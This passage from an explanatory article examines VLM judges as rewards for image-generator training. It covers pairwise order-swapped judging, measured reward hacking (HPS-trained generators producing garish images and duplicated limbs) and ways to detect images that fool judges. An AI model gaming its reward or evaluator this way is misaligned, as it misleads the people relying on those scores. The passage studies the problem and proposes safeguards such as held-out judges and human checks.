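If the desired answer is "Yes", the loss is 2.3 when the probability of "Yes" is 0.1 and falls to 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The method adjusts a small set of weights added to the generator, separately for each prompt and question. This takes at most three minutes on one A100 graphics card.

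One use is to teach generators common-sense facts. A pen standing in a glass of water should look bent, for example, but many generators draw it straight. GPT-4o (2024) wrote a question about each such fact, and the open VLM Idefics2 (2024) answered it during training. GPT-4o then graded the images with a yes or no. Training raised the accuracy of the generator Flux Schnell from 24.4% to 44.5%. Adding the missing facts to the prompt instead raised it to 50.7%, and doing both raised it to 62.0%. Using a different model for the final grading than for answering the training questions is a sensible precaution, but GPT-4o wasn't entirely independent because it had written those questions.

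The method can also use visual instructions. To control the thickness of the lines in a cartoon, the researchers drew a red line across the bottom of each generated image and asked the VLM whether the cartoon's lines matched its thickness. In one case the generator also turned the cartoon's black outlines red. The question didn't rule this out, and matching colours may have made a yes more likely. In another case, the generator raised the ground to make one marked point closer than another, as the question required. Both images arguably satisfied their questions as worded, so a more accurate judge might not have rejected them. To prevent such changes, the question would have to say what should stay the same.

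### Requiring agreement before training on a pair

Image compression offers a cleaner test, because the original image is the only right answer. Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a compression system, *VLIC*, whose decoder can produce different reconstructions from the same compressed file. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) receives the original and two reconstructions. It describes the flaws in each reconstruction, then rates the pair from −5 to 5, where a positive number means that the second is closer to the original.

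The judge rates each pair again with the order reversed. If r₁ is the rating with A first and r₂ the rating with B first, then

vote for B = sign(r₁ − r₂)

Sargent and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of reconstructions twice, swapping the order the second time. If the judge gives +2 both times, it is preferring whichever image comes second, so the ratings cancel out and neither reconstruction gets a vote. They found this happening with a pair of nearly identical reconstructions. They repeat the procedure with three random seeds, add up the votes, and keep the pair only if LPIPS also scores the winner as better. The training then makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely.

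Each pair takes six calls to the judge. With about 2,560 new pairs every 250 steps, the 8,000 training steps need roughly 490,000 calls.

In training, it makes sense to keep only the pairs on which the vision-language model and a metric such as LPIPS agree, because the generator can always make more. On a set of compressed images, Gemini agreed with people's overall preference 83.8% of the time and LPIPS 92.3%. If their errors were independent, this rule would discard 21% of the pairs and be right on 98% of the rest. The real accuracy is probably lower, since the errors may overlap and two reconstructions from the same file are often harder to tell apart than the pairs in that set.

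Sargent and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time. Lower is better for all the measures except PSNR. FD-DINO resembles FID but tends to agree better with human judgments.

| Version | FD-DINO | FID | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all safeguards | 67.83 | 2.31 | 0.278 | 21.68 |
| without LPIPS agreement | 67.68 | 2.10 | 0.280 | 21.29 |
| without repeated votes | 68.36 | 2.15 | 0.280 | 21.53 |
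| no training on preferences | 82.31 | 2.40 | 0.300 | 21.27 |

Training on preferences clearly helped, but the safeguards made little difference. Requiring agreement with LPIPS improved the two measures that compare each image with its original, one of which is LPIPS, and slightly worsened the other two.

The VLM's own contribution was also modest. At strong compression, people rated this system 20 Elo points higher than one trained on LPIPS preferences alone, and at weaker compression they rated it 9 points higher. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

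### Measured reward hacking

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked for hacking directly by training the generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. HPS is a network that predicts which images people prefer, GDino detects the requested objects, and ORM is a VLM trained to assess whether an image matches its prompt. GPT-4o (2024), which wasn't one of the rewards, graded the generated images from 0 to 1. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter generator.

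| Reward | Fits the prompt | Aesthetics | Realism | Realism with an added artifact judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Training with HPS led to the clearest reward hacking. The images became more attractive but less realistic, often with garish colours. ORM is the closest of the three rewards to a yes-or-no judge, and according to GPT-4o's evaluation it did not cause this harm. But Hong and colleagues found distorted objects and duplicated limbs with every reward. They also tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images, one with such defects and one without. ORM gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, so it would rarely discourage a generator from producing these defects.

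How serious the reward hacking looks depends on the grader. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, every reward improved all three of GPT-4o's scores, while several other automatic measures fell. GPT-4o may have missed some of the defects, as the judge in *ImagenWorld* did.

The artifact judge in the last column is Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), which answers one yes-or-no question, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that it answers "no". Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the question's wording automatically. The judge then scored the better image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding this reward made the images more realistic, but GPT-4o sometimes rated them less attractive. Combining HPS with GDino only partly reduced the problem, because neither reliably detects a malformed hand.

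Bhatnagar's comparison of VLM-picked images with images from a trained generator shows how little selection it takes to find mistakes that fool a judge. When a VLM picked each image from 16 candidates, Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) accepted 34.7% of the wrong picks. It accepted only 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained generator, whose reward was an object detector. It accepted 95% of the correct images in both groups. Selection might not explain the whole gap, since the two generators may make different kinds of mistakes anyway, but training against a VLM involves selecting among far more than 16 images.

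The reward itself overstated the progress even more than Bhatnagar's detector-based judge did. On prompts with objects it can recognise, it accepted 86% of the trained generator's correct images but only 62% of the correct picks from the original generator. The trained generator had apparently learned to draw correct images in a way that this reward is more likely to accept. It had also really improved, so a biased reward can still be useful for training, but the same reward shouldn't be used to measure the result.

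### Held-out judges and human checks

The obvious precaution is to evaluate the generator with a judge that played no part in its training. A VLM from another company may not be different enough, since the other VLMs that Bhatnagar tried made the same mistakes. He recommends using a different kind of judge from the one used as the reward, or checking images by hand. When both his VLM and his detector had to accept an image, they let through only 11% of the wrong picks and 7% of the trained generator's wrong images, though they also rejected more of the correct images.

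A held-out judge, one that doesn't supply the reward, is most useful during training. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out judge's pass rate falls, it's probably time to stop and look at the images. But once someone uses the held-out judge to choose among many training runs, the selection can favor runs whose images it wrongly passes, just as training can with the judge that supplies the reward.

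*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, recommends using simple measures to filter images, VLM judges to assess their meaning, and people to calibrate the judges. For training, people should label some of the accepted images before the first run. In the example with 5% correct images, a sample of 100 accepted images would contain about 85 wrong ones, enough to justify fixing the judge before training. Repeating this at later checkpoints shows whether precision is falling. People should also label a random sample of all the images each time, because accepted images alone don't show how many correct ones the judge rejects.

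A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator also limits the damage, but it limits the improvement too. Bhatnagar compared two public versions of the same generator. According to his two judges, the version trained with such a penalty got 68% of its images right, and the version trained without it got 58%. The two versions may also differ in other ways, such as the length of training.

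*Dual-Process Image Generation* suggests collecting the images that fool a judge and adding them to the VLM's training data, so that the next judge is harder to fool.
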